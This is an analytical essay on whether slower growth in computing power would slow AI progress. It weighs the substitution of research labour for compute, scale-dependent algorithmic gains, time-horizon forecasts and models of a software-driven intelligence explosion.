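| Moderate (σ = 1) | 1.3 times | 2.2 times | 10 times |
| Poor (σ = 0.5) | 1.2 times | 1.4 times | 1.5 times |

If researchers substitute poorly for computing power, research effort can never exceed 1.5 times its original level, however many researchers join. Effort has a ceiling whenever σ is below 1, but that ceiling can be high. If σ is 0.89, for example, effort can rise about 27-fold.

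The table slightly overstates the benefit of using AIs as researchers, because they run on chips, as experiments do. If the supply of chips is fixed, more AI labour leaves less compute for experiments.

How easily labour can substitute for compute also determines how a compute slowdown affects algorithms. Suppose labour and experimental compute both triple every year and r, counting all inputs, is 1, so A triples too. Compute growth then falls to 1.4-fold a year while labour keeps tripling. In the long run, A still grows about threefold a year if substitution is easy, but only 1.8-fold if it is moderate and 1.4-fold if it is poor. Whitfill and colleagues, who give the formula for the moderate case, think labour growth could plausibly slow along with compute growth. If so, substitution would matter much less.

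Some models of automated research leave out the need for computing power. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) acknowledges that labour may be of little use without computing power for experiments, but models only how well AI labour can replace human labour.

### What companies' choices reveal

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tries to estimate σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, using 27 observations that each cover one company in one year.

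They assumed that companies choose the cheapest combination of staff and compute for the research they want to do. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over this period, so they could estimate σ from how much the companies' compute per employee increased.

This gave a σ of 2.58, which means that labour and compute can easily replace each other. But experiments may have to get bigger as the leading models do, so Whitfill and Wu repeated the analysis with the number of frontier-scale experiments, meaning research compute divided by the compute used for training. The estimate fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

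The two results differ so much because compute became cheaper while frontier-scale experiments became more expensive. If the price of compute halves while the leading models become ten times as large, a frontier-scale experiment costs five times as much.

Meanwhile, compute took up a growing share of the companies' spending. If research depends on the number of calculations, compute had become cheaper, so the companies were probably using it to replace labour. If research depends on the number of frontier-scale experiments, compute had become more expensive, and the companies would hardly have spent a larger share on it if labour could have taken its place.

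The answer depends on whether useful experiments have to grow with the leading models, which Whitfill and Wu do not claim to know. The data are better for the version that counts calculations, but they note that adding training compute to the analysis changed the estimate, which should not have happened if this version were correct.

That test is weaker than it looks. Whitfill and Wu had no separate figures for research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute at every company in every year. Accounting for training compute then leaves only the number of employees to explain, so the estimate would probably have changed whichever version was correct.

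The ratio of one third comes from a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that only a tenth went to final runs that year, which implies a ratio of about nine. Using the wrong ratio doesn't affect σ if the true ratio was constant, because σ depends only on changes. Whitfill and Wu say the estimate based on frontier-scale experiments could be badly wrong if the ratio changed a lot.

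The estimate based on calculations is also fragile. It falls to 1.49 when the data start in 2020, and to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculate the price of compute differently. A value below 1 implies a ceiling on what labour can achieve, though they describe the results as qualitatively similar. The estimate based on frontier-scale experiments is close to zero or negative in every check.

Even perfect data from this period would describe a different situation from automated research, because the companies were giving each employee more compute, while automation would provide much more labour for each unit of compute.

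Whether AI researchers on a fixed stock of chips can cause self-sustaining acceleration depends heavily on σ. Whitfill and Wu show that if σ is above 1, the acceleration is possible as long as r for all inputs is above 1. If σ is exactly 1 and labour's weight is one third, r has to be above 3. If σ is below 1, the acceleration is impossible unless discoveries get easier as algorithms improve, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible. Chan and colleagues take the possibility of an intelligence explosion very seriously, but they accept that one driven by software alone seems impossible if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs.

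### Why bigger experiments need not mean slower research

If only frontier-scale experiments matter, slower growth in compute would not slow research, though extra labour could not speed it up either. The number of such experiments depends on the ratio of research compute to training compute, which stays the same when both grow more slowly. The argument that slower growth in experimental compute slows the discovery of better algorithms therefore works only if the number of calculations matters as well.

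This version also fits poorly with the evidence that discoveries get harder. Whitfill and Wu assume a constant ratio of research to training compute, so each company could run the same number of frontier-scale experiments every year. If labour couldn't replace experiments, research effort hardly grew. With discoveries getting harder, algorithms should then have improved more and more slowly, but they improved at a fairly steady rate. Either discoveries in AI do not get much harder, or researchers learned to get more out of each experiment. The second explanation seems more likely, and it would mean that large experiments are less strictly necessary than an elasticity of zero implies.

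### Gains that depend on scale

Slower growth in computing power could also reduce the benefit of algorithms that researchers have already discovered. Gundlach and colleagues found that some algorithmic improvements help far more in large training runs than in small ones.

Researchers started with a small transformer and replaced its modern components with older ones, one at a time. The components included the method for encoding word order, the optimiser that adjusts the model's internal numbers, and the schedule that sets the size of those adjustments. For each change, they measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same performance. Most of the modern components reduced the compute needed by less than half.

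The improvements also overlapped. Together with the switch to the transformer from an older design called the LSTM (long short-term memory network), they made training 7.9 times as efficient, less than the 21.7 times expected from multiplying the individual gains.

Gundlach and colleagues then trained models of several sizes to find out which gains depend on scale. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew from about 8-fold at a modest level of performance to 29-fold at a higher one. By contrast, transformers improved with size at almost the same rate with or without the later components, so the benefit of those components barely depended on scale.

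They identified one other scale-dependent improvement, a better way to divide compute between model size and training data. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most additional compute into larger models. Two years later Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. The earlier rule wasted little compute in small training runs but more and more as runs grew.

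| Change | Estimated gain in efficiency at 2023 scale | Depends on scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352 times | Yes |
| Better balance of model size and data | 3.7 times | Yes |
| Other changes they could account for | 2.6 times | No |
| Total | 3,360 times | |

The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale, where each tenfold gain counts equally. The total is 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues estimated. Better data or many small, untested improvements might explain the difference.

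The same algorithms help much less in small training runs. For runs of 10^16 calculations, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that progress over the period might have been only 20-fold, or about 1.3-fold a year, compared with 2.1-fold a year for developers whose training runs kept growing.

If compute stopped growing today, developers would keep the gains they already have. A new scale-dependent method would still help them more than it would help someone with a small budget, because their runs are already very large. But they would lose the part of measured progress that comes from using existing methods in ever larger runs.

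Researchers would also find it harder to recognise good new methods. An algorithm that performs worse than others in small runs may perform better in large ones, and a researcher who can't do a large run might abandon it.

The evidence that some gains depend on scale is stronger than the evidence about how large those gains are. The largest models in these experiments had only 29 million parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), so the 352-fold figure relies on a very long extrapolation. It also depends on how well the LSTMs performed, and more careful tuning might have improved them. The study includes no experiments on training data and nothing introduced after 2023, so it provides little evidence about reasoning training.

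### When algorithms have to wait for compute

In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues consider an extreme version of this dependence. The usual formula makes AI capabilities (C) depend on A × T. They replace it with:

C = min(A, T) × T

Here better algorithms help only if there is enough training compute to use them. The table shows what happens when T stays at 100.

| A | Usual formula, A × T | Extreme case, min(A, T) × T |
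|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |

Once A reaches 100, better algorithms add nothing until T rises. If T then doubles to 200, capabilities quadruple to 40,000, because developers benefit from both the extra calculations and algorithms they could not fully use before. With a fixed stock of chips, automated researchers could therefore find excellent algorithms without making AI systems any more capable.

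This is a limiting case, not an estimate. Gundlach and colleagues found some gains that do not depend on scale, and even the transformer was better than the LSTM in small runs. But the formula shows why rapid research progress need not lead to rapid progress in capabilities.

### Whether growing compute shaped the research

Cunningham and colleagues also offer a reply to this argument. Researchers may have found methods that work best in large runs because they expected runs to keep growing. A company that will soon have ten times as much compute has little reason to look for ways to improve small runs. It also has little reason to look for methods that need far more compute than it will ever have, and it couldn't test them.

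If compute stopped growing, companies would have a reason to look for methods that use a fixed amount more efficiently. Economists call this kind of shift in research "directed technical change." Academic laboratories with small budgets already look for such methods to some extent. If the methods worked well enough, AI systems could keep improving themselves quickly on a fixed stock of chips.

Some evidence suggests that progress at a fixed scale can be fast. Contributors to the NanoGPT speedrun cut training time more than 20-fold in two years on the same chips. Cunningham and colleagues also report that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. GPT-2 was already a transformer, so none of this gain came from the switch from LSTMs to transformers.

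These gains are much larger than those Gundlach and colleagues found in small runs. Part of the difference is that training time also falls when software uses the chips more efficiently, whereas Gundlach and colleagues counted only calculations. Better training data could explain some of the rest.

But the people who made small runs faster could borrow ideas from companies with rapidly growing budgets, so neither example shows how fast small runs would improve if nobody's compute were growing. The reply is a good reason not to assume that future methods must depend on scale as past ones did, but changing direction would take time and might yield less than the old direction did.

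### Learning from smaller runs

Researchers can run fewer large experiments by predicting the results of large training runs from small ones. If a run using a thousandth of the computing power needed to train a leading model gives a reliable answer, a company can run a thousand such experiments with the computing power of one full-size run.

Running experiments at a small fraction of full size doesn't by itself remove the bottleneck. When the leading models become ten times as large, experiments at a thousandth of their size do too. Whitfill and Wu point out that a fixed advantage of this kind changes neither their estimate of σ nor the conditions for an intelligence explosion. To keep up with growing models on a fixed research budget, researchers would have to make reliable predictions from ever smaller fractions of the full size.

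Small runs can be informative. Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, each of which uses the same algorithms throughout. Time horizons rose fairly predictably with training compute over about four orders of magnitude, at a similar rate in both families. The gains levelled off somewhat for the largest models, but less so after an adjustment for how well developers had balanced model size and data. The evidence is limited because it covers only two families.

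In their own experiments, Gundlach and colleagues detected the transformer's growing advantage by comparing very small models of several sizes. Researchers can therefore sometimes discover that a method's advantage depends on scale without doing a large training run.

Small experiments can mislead, however. Kaplan and colleagues got the rule for balancing model size and training data wrong, partly because they derived it from such small models. By 2023, a developer who still followed their rule would have used about 3.7 times as much compute as necessary.

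Extrapolation is probably most reliable for modest changes to a familiar design, since most components Gundlach and colleagues tested behaved similarly at every size. It is less reliable for new designs, which they credit with most past gains.

### Cheaper and better-chosen experiments

Companies could also get more experiments out of the chips they have, which often sit idle when jobs fail or while researchers fix bugs. Denain and Wu assume that even final pre-training runs achieve only 15% to 35% of the chips' maximum speed. AI agents could replace some compute with labour by preventing failures and keeping chips busy. But a company that already uses 20% of its chips' capacity can gain at most a factor of five this way, and realistically much less.

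More efficient algorithms reduce the compute that experiments need, but they also make the leading models more powerful for the same training compute. Whitfill and Wu argue that if experiments have to keep up with those models, the two effects cancel out and a company can run no more frontier-scale experiments than before. By this argument, better algorithms ease the limit that compute places on research only if researchers can learn what they need from less powerful models.

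Choosing experiments more carefully could save more compute. Karpathy's agent tried about 700 changes to find 20 that worked. With perfect foresight, it would have needed only a thirty-fifth as many tests. Perfect foresight is impossible, and failed experiments can teach researchers something, but even halving the number of failures would free up a lot of compute.

AI systems are getting better at such choices. Chan and colleagues cite evidence that in some situations AI systems are better than people at predicting which research ideas will work. Cunningham and colleagues describe Anthropic's comparison of AI research decisions made by people and by AI systems. The company's Mythos Preview model beat the human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025.

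A 64% success rate doesn't measure how much compute better decisions would save. If most of the winning choices were only slightly better, the saving could be small. The agents in METR's speedrun tests also wasted many experiments, partly because of METR's set-up. AI judgement is perhaps the most promising way around the bottleneck, but nobody has shown that it greatly reduces the number of experiments a research programme needs.

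### Experiments that would settle the question

The most direct way to measure σ would be to give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experimental compute, then compare their progress. Cunningham and colleagues propose this but note that it would be expensive. Using AI agents in place of people would cost less. An even cheaper option would be for companies to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice as many researchers, twice as much compute, or both.

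It would be hard to distinguish easy substitution from poor substitution with the survey, because few managers could guess accurately enough. In the earlier example, doubling labour raises research effort by about 30% when σ is 2 and by 20% when σ is 0.5. A tenfold increase in labour separates the two cases much better, because effort triples when σ is 2 and rises only 40% when σ is 0.5. Agents make tenfold increases practical, though they may rely on experiments more or less than people do.

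A company could find out whether useful experiments must grow with the leading models by testing many proposed improvements at several model sizes. It would check whether the improvements that work best in small runs also work best in large ones. Repeating this as models grow would show whether the smallest experiment that reliably predicts large-scale results grows too. Companies already run experiments at various scales before a final training run, so some may have much of the data.

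AI companies could also publish how much compute they spend on experiments each year, which would replace Whitfill and Wu's assumption of one third with real figures. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report how they divide research spending between people, experiments and AI systems that do research.

Testing whether research would change direction requires a longer trial. One group of teams could work with a fixed amount of compute for a year or more while another group's compute kept growing. The two groups would have to keep their results from each other until the end so that the first couldn't borrow the second's discoveries. Researchers could then compare both groups' methods in small and large runs. If the teams with fixed compute found methods that kept improving small runs, the past dependence on scale would look more like a consequence of growing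 budgets.

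## What a compute slowdown would do to the pace of progress

If research needs computing power as much as training does, a compute slowdown slows progress in two ways, because training runs grow more slowly and so does the number of experiments that lead to better algorithms. When Whitfill and colleagues modeled this, halving the growth rate of compute halved the growth rate of time horizons.

These are exponential growth rates, so half of fourfold growth a year is twofold growth a year.

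### Where the rule comes from

Whitfill and colleagues assume that a model's time horizon depends only on effective compute, A × T. Suppose that 1% more effective compute makes the time horizon γ% longer. Then:

growth rate of time horizon = γ × (growth rate of A + growth rate of T)

They also assume that experimental compute is the only input to research on algorithms. By the long-run rule for the idea production function, A then grows r times as fast as E:

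growth rate of time horizon = γ × (r × growth rate of E + growth rate of T)

Finally, they assume that companies divide their research compute between experiments and final training runs in constant proportions. E and T then both grow as fast as the total:

growth rate of time horizon = γ × (1 + r) × growth rate of research compute

If γ and r stay constant, time-horizon growth and compute growth rise and fall together. A forecaster then needs only the past ratio of the two growth rates, not the values of γ or r. This helps because estimates of r for all inputs range from 0.4 to 2.1.

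### What the rule takes for granted

The evidence that γ is constant comes mainly from OpenAI's history. Between 2018 and 2025 its research compute and its models' time horizons both grew at steady rates, and at nearly the same rate. (The compute figures are estimates. Whitfill and colleagues took OpenAI's spending from tax filings and Epoch AI's data, then guessed which chips it used, at what price and how efficiently.)

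Two steady trends show only that γ × (1 + r) was constant. Compute growth never slowed during those years, so the data can't show what happens when it does. The graph would look the same if time horizons had grown steadily for some reason unrelated to compute.

The most important assumption is that labour, whether human or AI, doesn't limit research, which rules out self-sustaining acceleration. Whitfill and colleagues say that their forecasts apply only if computing power is the bottleneck, or until such an acceleration begins.

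An appendix examines how much human labour would change the result. It gives labour a weight of two thirds in research effort and assumes staff numbers grow 1.6-fold a year, as OpenAI's had. Halving compute growth then reduces time-horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

Faster hiring would help more. Cunningham and colleagues cite a range of staff growth rates for leading companies, the highest of which is a tripling every year. If staff grew that fast while compute grew 4.5-fold, the same formula gives a reduction of about 37%. More hiring could therefore soften the slowdown but not prevent most of it, at least if researchers substitute for compute only moderately well, as the formula assumes.

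### The test on Llama and Qwen

Comparing models within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families tests one part of this argument, the link between effective compute and time horizons. If the argument is right, each family's results should lie on a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales, and the lines should have the same slope.

Whitfill and colleagues fitted a single slope to 30 data points, letting each combination of model family and benchmark start at its own level. The slope explained 90.6% of the remaining variation (R² = 0.906).

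The lines may have levelled off at the top because Meta trained every Llama 3.1 model on the same text, so the largest had too little data for its size. To adjust for this, Whitfill and colleagues replaced each model's compute with the minimum a well-balanced training run would have needed to perform as well, which raised the R² to 0.949.

They estimate γ at 0.454, so ten times the effective compute makes time horizons about 2.8 times as long. If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, this estimate implies that time horizons double every seven months, matching the rate METR found for 2019 to 2025 in its original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025).

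The close match is partly luck. Whitfill and colleagues ran the calculation backwards to estimate how fast A grows and got 3.5-fold a year, but the 95% confidence interval ran from about 2-fold to 37-fold.

They also estimated many of the time horizons indirectly, from benchmark scores. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) describes this method and warns that estimates from an overall score can be far off when a model's time horizon is much shorter or longer than the benchmark's typical task. For the Llama models, they also had direct measurements on METR's own tasks, but these were less careful than usual.

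Even a slight levelling off changes the forecast considerably. A slightly curved line fits the adjusted data a little better than a straight one, with an R² of 0.972. If the true relationship is curved, each further gain in time horizon needs more effective compute than the last. In that version of the forecast, a compute slowdown delays AI's ability to do week-long tasks at 50% reliability by seven years, compared with two years in the main version. Thirty data points from two model families aren't enough to determine which version is right.

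The test also doesn't show whether experiments drive algorithmic progress, because the algorithms within each family don't change. That part of the rule is based on the idea production function and on the mixed evidence about how much research depends on compute.

### Why the delay is longest for long and reliable tasks

Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's projections of its compute spending up to 2030 for their forecasts, as The Information reported them in September 2025. They assumed that spending would keep growing at the 2029–2030 rate after that and that computation would keep getting cheaper at its past rate.

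If growth in computing power slows after about 2028, AI would be able to complete month-long tasks with 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. It would reach 80% reliability on those tasks seven years later than it would without the slowdown.

A simpler example shows why the second delay is longer. Suppose the best model has a time horizon of two hours at 50% reliability, and time horizons double every seven months. After three years, compute growth slows and each doubling takes 21 months. METR found that time horizons are roughly five times shorter at 80% reliability, so the same model starts at 24 minutes.

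| Length of task | Delay at 50% reliability | Delay at 80% reliability |
|---|---|---|
| One day (8 hours) | None | None |
| One week (40 hours) | None | 1.8 years |
| One month (167 hours) | 1.4 years | 4.2 years |
| One year (2,000 hours) | 5.6 years | 8.3 years |

The slowdown doesn't delay milestones that models reach before it starts. Once it starts, each doubling of the time horizon takes 14 months longer than it would have. Longer tasks are delayed more because they need more doublings, and most of the extra ones happen after the slowdown starts. Requiring 80% reliability shortens the time horizon fivefold, which is about 2.3 doublings, so it adds another 2.7 years to the delay for the longest tasks.

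Many jobs require more than 80% reliability. In a note on the limits of its measure, METR (2026) says that some tasks are worth automating only if AI succeeds at least 98% of the time. If success rates fall with task length as they have on average in METR's tests, the time horizon at 98% is about 90 times shorter than at 50%. In the example, this would delay month-long tasks at 98% reliability by nine years. METR hasn't measured success rates precisely enough to confirm the factor of 90, but the delay would clearly be longer than at 80%.

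METR also warns that doubling the time horizon doesn't double the amount of work AI can automate, partly because the remaining failures may be more complex and take people longer to fix. So if time horizons grow more slowly, automation won't necessarily slow by the same amount.

The published delays imply a slowdown about as large as the one in this example. The three-year difference between the four-year and seven-year delays means that each doubling of the time horizon takes nearly two years, about 15 months longer than before. Since OpenAI's compute and time horizons have grown at about the same rate, this corresponds to compute growing only 1.4- to 1.5-fold a year, little more than cheaper computation would provide without any growth in spending.

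### The double effect in numbers

Suppose training compute grows 4.5-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, so effective compute grows 13.5-fold. Suppose also that research effort triples each year and r for all inputs is 1. Then growth in every input, including training compute, falls to 1.4-fold a year.

In the long run, algorithmic efficiency also grows 1.4-fold a year, and effective compute grows 1.4 × 1.4 = 1.96-fold. On a logarithmic scale, where each doubling counts equally, this is 26% of the earlier pace:

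ln 1.96 / ln 13.5 = 0.26

If compute growth slowed, progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index would fall from 17 points a year to a little over 4, so gains that used to take one year would take almost four.

If only training compute had slowed, effective compute would still have grown 4.2-fold a year, and a year's progress would have taken 1.8 years. The slowdown in research accounts for the rest of the delay.

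People sometimes overlook this second effect. In *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, an online forum discussion, one commenter argued that even a permanent ban on larger training runs would at most roughly double the time AI takes to reach a given level, because research on algorithms uses many small runs, which would continue. The result is similar in the example if training compute is frozen and research is unaffected. Efficiency still triples every year, and progress takes 2.4 times as long.

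But a general shortage of chips would affect the small runs too. Another commenter objected that comparing the past contributions of compute and algorithms is useful for forecasting but doesn't show what causes research to advance. In the example, algorithms contribute 42% of the growth in effective compute, but much of that contribution would disappear if experiments stopped growing.

Harder discoveries make the slowdown worse. The table shows how long a year's worth of the old progress takes if r changes at the same time:

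| r from now on | Inputs grow as before | All inputs grow 1.4-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.7 years | 2.6 years |
| 1 | 1 year | 3.9 years |
| 0.5 | 1.3 years | 5.2 years |

If r falls to 0.5 while inputs keep growing fast, a year's progress takes about three months longer. The same fall adds 15 months if it happens after inputs have slowed. If researchers stopped finding better algorithms altogether, growth in training compute would be the only source of progress, and a year's progress would take 7.7 years.

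Between the two columns, slower growth in inputs makes progress about four times slower in every row, whatever r is, as the proportionality rule implies. A low r slows progress both before and after the slowdown, so it has little effect on the ratio between the two rates.

The same reasoning helps with the uncertainty about how fast algorithmic efficiency grows. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses annual growth of about 4-fold for compute and cites 6-fold for algorithms, but conservatively puts growth in effective compute at 10-fold. If algorithmic efficiency grew 10-fold a year because research effort tripled, r was about 2.1. With inputs growing 1.4-fold, progress would then fall to 27% of its earlier pace, almost the same as in the original example.

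The absolute pace does depend on the estimate, since effective compute would still grow 2.8-fold a year instead of about twofold. The calculation also assumes that growing research inputs caused the fast gains. If a one-off discovery such as reasoning training caused them, the fast gains could end even if compute kept growing.

### How long before anyone notices

The figures in the example describe the long run. For several years after compute slows, algorithms improve faster than the long-run rule says.

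This happens because a slowdown reduces the growth of research effort, not its level. On the first day of the slowdown, companies have as many researchers and chips as the day before, and make discoveries as fast. The growth rate of A then adjusts according to an equation that Cunningham and colleagues derive from the idea production function. In the notation used here:

rate at which the growth rate of A changes = λ × growth rate of R − β × growth rate of A

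The left side measures a proportional change, and it stays negative until A grows at its long-run rate. With λ and β both equal to 1, the example develops like this:

| Year after the slowdown | Growth of A | Growth of effective compute | Share of the earlier pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 times | 3.2 times | 45% |
| 2 | 1.8 times | 2.5 times | 35% |
| 3 | 1.6 times | 2.3 times | 31% |
| 5 | 1.5 times | 2.1 times | 28% |
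| Long run | 1.4 times | 2.0 times | 26% |

The first "year" of progress after the slowdown takes about 2.6 years, rather than the 3.9 years implied by the long-run rule. Over time, the extra discoveries put AI about 1.8 years ahead of that rule. If λ and β were both one half, research would adjust more slowly and the lead would be about 3.5 years.

Whitfill and colleagues probably overestimate the delays to distant milestones by a year or two because they leave out this adjustment. They expect it to take only slightly longer during a slowdown than it does now, but its half-life is about two years when inputs grow 1.4-fold a year.

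Companies could also hide a slowdown for a while by giving final training runs a larger share of their chips. Epoch AI thinks this could keep training compute growing fivefold a year for one or two years after investment in compute slows. Experiments would get a smaller share. Suppose a company spends a tenth of its research compute on final runs, as OpenAI did in 2024, and its total compute grows 1.4-fold a year. Increasing training compute 4.5-fold would raise that share to about a third within a year, and experimental compute would hardly grow. A second such year would require more compute than the company has. New models would seem to improve as fast as before during the first year, but running fewer experiments than planned would slow the algorithmic improvements available to later models.

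The effect could also come sooner. Growth in training compute could slow before growth in the chip supply does if training runs stop getting longer, as Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) also predicts.

Gains that depend on scale would also shrink immediately. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a series of transformers of the same design, each trained with more compute than the last. Algorithmic efficiency seems to rise 63% a year when these models are compared with the older LSTM design, but not at all when they are compared with an ordinary transformer. The 63% comes entirely from using the same algorithm with compute that grows about fourfold a year. If compute grew 1.4-fold a year instead, the apparent gain would fall to about 12% a year.

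To predict how a compute slowdown would affect progress, it would help to know how much algorithms improve when compute stays the same. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) measures algorithmic progress both as the reduction in compute needed to reach a given capability and as the increase in capability for a given amount of compute. The two measures describe the same progress if algorithmic gains don't depend on scale. If the gains do depend on scale, the second measure is a better guide to what companies could achieve with compute that hardly grows.

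A slowdown could also prolong itself. The forecasts take OpenAI's spending as given, but spending depends on revenue, which depends on how much better AI gets. Cunningham and colleagues note that even minor obstacles to releasing models would slow revenue and therefore further scaling. Slower improvement could have the same effect. Customers might still spend more each year as they find new uses for existing models, so it isn't clear how strong this effect would be.

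### What has happened since the forecast

OpenAI has raised its compute plans since Whitfill and colleagues made their forecast in November 2025. It has committed $50 billion for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. If each dollar also buys 1.4 times as much computation, OpenAI would get about four times as much compute as in 2025, compared with past growth of roughly 3.3-fold a year. The comparison is rough because the forecast counts only research compute, while the $50 billion also covers other uses.

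Higher spending on compute would bring milestones forward but wouldn't prevent the slowdown. If OpenAI had twice the compute it projected for every future year, the model implies that time horizons would eventually be about twice as long. During the slow period, when each doubling takes nearly two years, milestones would arrive nearly two years earlier, but the growth rate after 2028 would be the same. If OpenAI raised its spending only for the next few years, growth would slow even more sharply afterwards.

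The recent growth of time horizons is a bigger problem for the model. Thomas Kwa, a main author of METR's original paper, reports in *Thomas Kwa's Shortform*, a collection of his posts, that time horizons rose about sixfold in the nine months after the paper. Doubling every seven months would have given only a 2.4-fold rise. Kwa puts the error bars at about a factor of two in each direction, and more for the newest models. The exact rate is therefore uncertain, but the sixfold rise roughly fits the three-month doubling time since 2024 that Chan and colleagues report.

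With γ at 0.454, effective compute would have to grow about 450-fold a year for time horizons to double every three months. Even the highest estimate for algorithmic efficiency, combined with 4.5-fold growth in training compute, gives only 270-fold growth. The rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index suggests eight- or ninefold growth. If that is right, a three-month doubling time means γ must have risen to about 1.3, so each gain in effective compute now lengthens time horizons much more than it used to.

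This is the opposite of the levelling off in the Llama and Qwen data. Whitfill and colleagues point out that their forecasts overstate the delays if γ rises over time. Perhaps reasoning training and practice on agent tasks improve the ability to do long tasks more than other abilities. AI systems may also already be speeding up research, a possibility the model excludes.

Growth in time horizons has sped up without a matching acceleration in compute, and the world's stock of AI computing power has even grown more slowly than before. So the growth of time horizons was not strictly proportional to the growth of compute in the first period that could really test that relationship. Compute may still matter as much as Whitfill and colleagues think, but something else can clearly change the pace of progress too.

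A faster starting pace also makes the forecast's dates look too late. Suppose the best models had a 50% time horizon of 16 hours in mid-2026, about the most that METR's tasks can measure reliably. Month-long tasks would then be 3.4 doublings away. At three months per doubling, AI systems would reach them in spring 2027, before the compute slowdown in the forecast begins. If progress had instead slowed to a quarter of that pace in mid-2026, they would reach month-long tasks around the end of 2029, still more than three years before 2033. At the slower pace, they would reach 80% reliability on month-long tasks in about 2032.

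## Whether automated research can make up for both

Forecasts in which a compute slowdown delays AI by years usually assume that AI contributes nothing to research. If AI systems do the research, each improvement in them also increases the labour available to produce the next one.

The automated research workforce could be very large. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips can generate about 10^13 tokens a day, and that a model uses about 500,000 tokens on research that would take a person one working day. That is equivalent to 20 million researchers, or 2 to 200 million with a tenfold margin either way. The estimate assumes that systems as good as expert researchers would cost no more to run than today's models, and it counts all of the company's inference compute, including what it now uses to serve customers.

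### When the loop speeds up

Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and nothing else holds it back. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so research effort rises in proportion to A. Putting A in place of R in the idea production function gives:

growth rate of A = c × A^λ / A^β = c × A^(λ−β)

Here c is a constant. When A doubles, the extra labour multiplies the pace of progress by 2^λ, while harder discoveries divide it by 2^β. Progress therefore accelerates if λ is larger than β, that is, if r for labour is above 1.

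The table shows how many months each doubling of A takes if the first one takes 4.5 months.

| r for labour | 1st doubling | 3rd | 5th | 9th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 (λ = 1.40, β = 1.01) | 4.5 | 2.6 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 (λ = 1, β = 1) | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 0.9 (λ = 0.9, β = 1) | 4.5 | 5.2 | 5.9 | 7.8 |

The top row uses values Chan and colleagues took from Ho and Whitfill's estimates. Each doubling multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or 1.31, so the next doubling takes only 76% as long. The pace becomes ten times faster after about 8.5 doublings, which Chan and colleagues round up to nine. Nine doublings take about 17 months. A year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

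The arithmetic is correct, but the formula can't hold for much longer than that, because it gives infinite efficiency after 19 months. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that it breaks down in the limit, and that economists have tested such models only against growth of a few per cent a year. Ord's point that rounds of improvement can't become arbitrarily short suggests the formula would fail before the 19 months were up.

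The result also depends on λ and β separately, not just on their ratio. If both were half as large, r would still be 1.4, but reaching a tenfold faster pace would take 32 months and about 17 doublings. The λ of 1.40 is probably too high, since it seems to include the effect of growing compute.

Chan and colleagues also assume that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to A. That is reasonable if A measures how efficiently a model runs. But the 4.5-month doubling time refers to training efficiency, which produces more capable models, and nobody knows how many ordinary researchers a more capable model is worth. The assumption could be too pessimistic, because perhaps no number of mediocre researchers can replace one genius.

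The calculation is cautious in one respect, because it starts from today's pace and assumes no immediate gain from replacing thousands of people with millions of AI researchers.

Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden also hold compute constant in their simulations for Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* The results suggest that AI progress over a year could easily be more than 3 times as fast as before and might be more than 10 times as fast, but would not reach 30 times without a major new paradigm. Davidson and Houlden say readers shouldn't trust the exact numbers.

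### Putting the compute limit back

Now suppose that research needs experiments as well as labour, and that each carries half the weight. AI researchers supply all the labour, so labour grows with A × K, the efficiency of the software times the inference compute that runs it. Research effort then grows as follows:

growth rate of R = ½ × growth rate of E + ½ × (growth rate of A + growth rate of K)

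After the compute slowdown, experimental, inference and training compute all grow 1.4-fold a year. In the long run A grows r times as fast as R, where r counts all inputs. Solving for A gives:

growth rate of A = r × growth rate of compute / (1 − r/2)

The next table compares the resulting growth in effective compute with the earlier pace of 13.5-fold a year. The last column shows how fast it would grow if human labour grew 1.4-fold a year and AI did none of the research.

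| r, all inputs | Growth of A per year | Growth of effective compute per year | Share of earlier pace | Share without automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.3 times | 1.8 times | 22% | 19% |
| 1 | 2.0 times | 2.7 times | 39% | 26% |
| 1.5 | 7.5 times | 10.5 times | 90% | 32% |
| 2 or more | Keeps rising | Keeps rising | No limit | 39% at r = 2 |

Automation hardly helps if r is 0.5, but it cancels most of the slowdown if r is 1.5. Estimates of r for all inputs range from 0.4 to 2.1, so they are consistent with almost every outcome in the table.

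The 90% figure is slightly too high. If r had been 1.5 all along while research effort tripled every year, A would have grown 5.2-fold a year and effective compute about 23-fold. The pace after the slowdown would then be 75% of the earlier pace.

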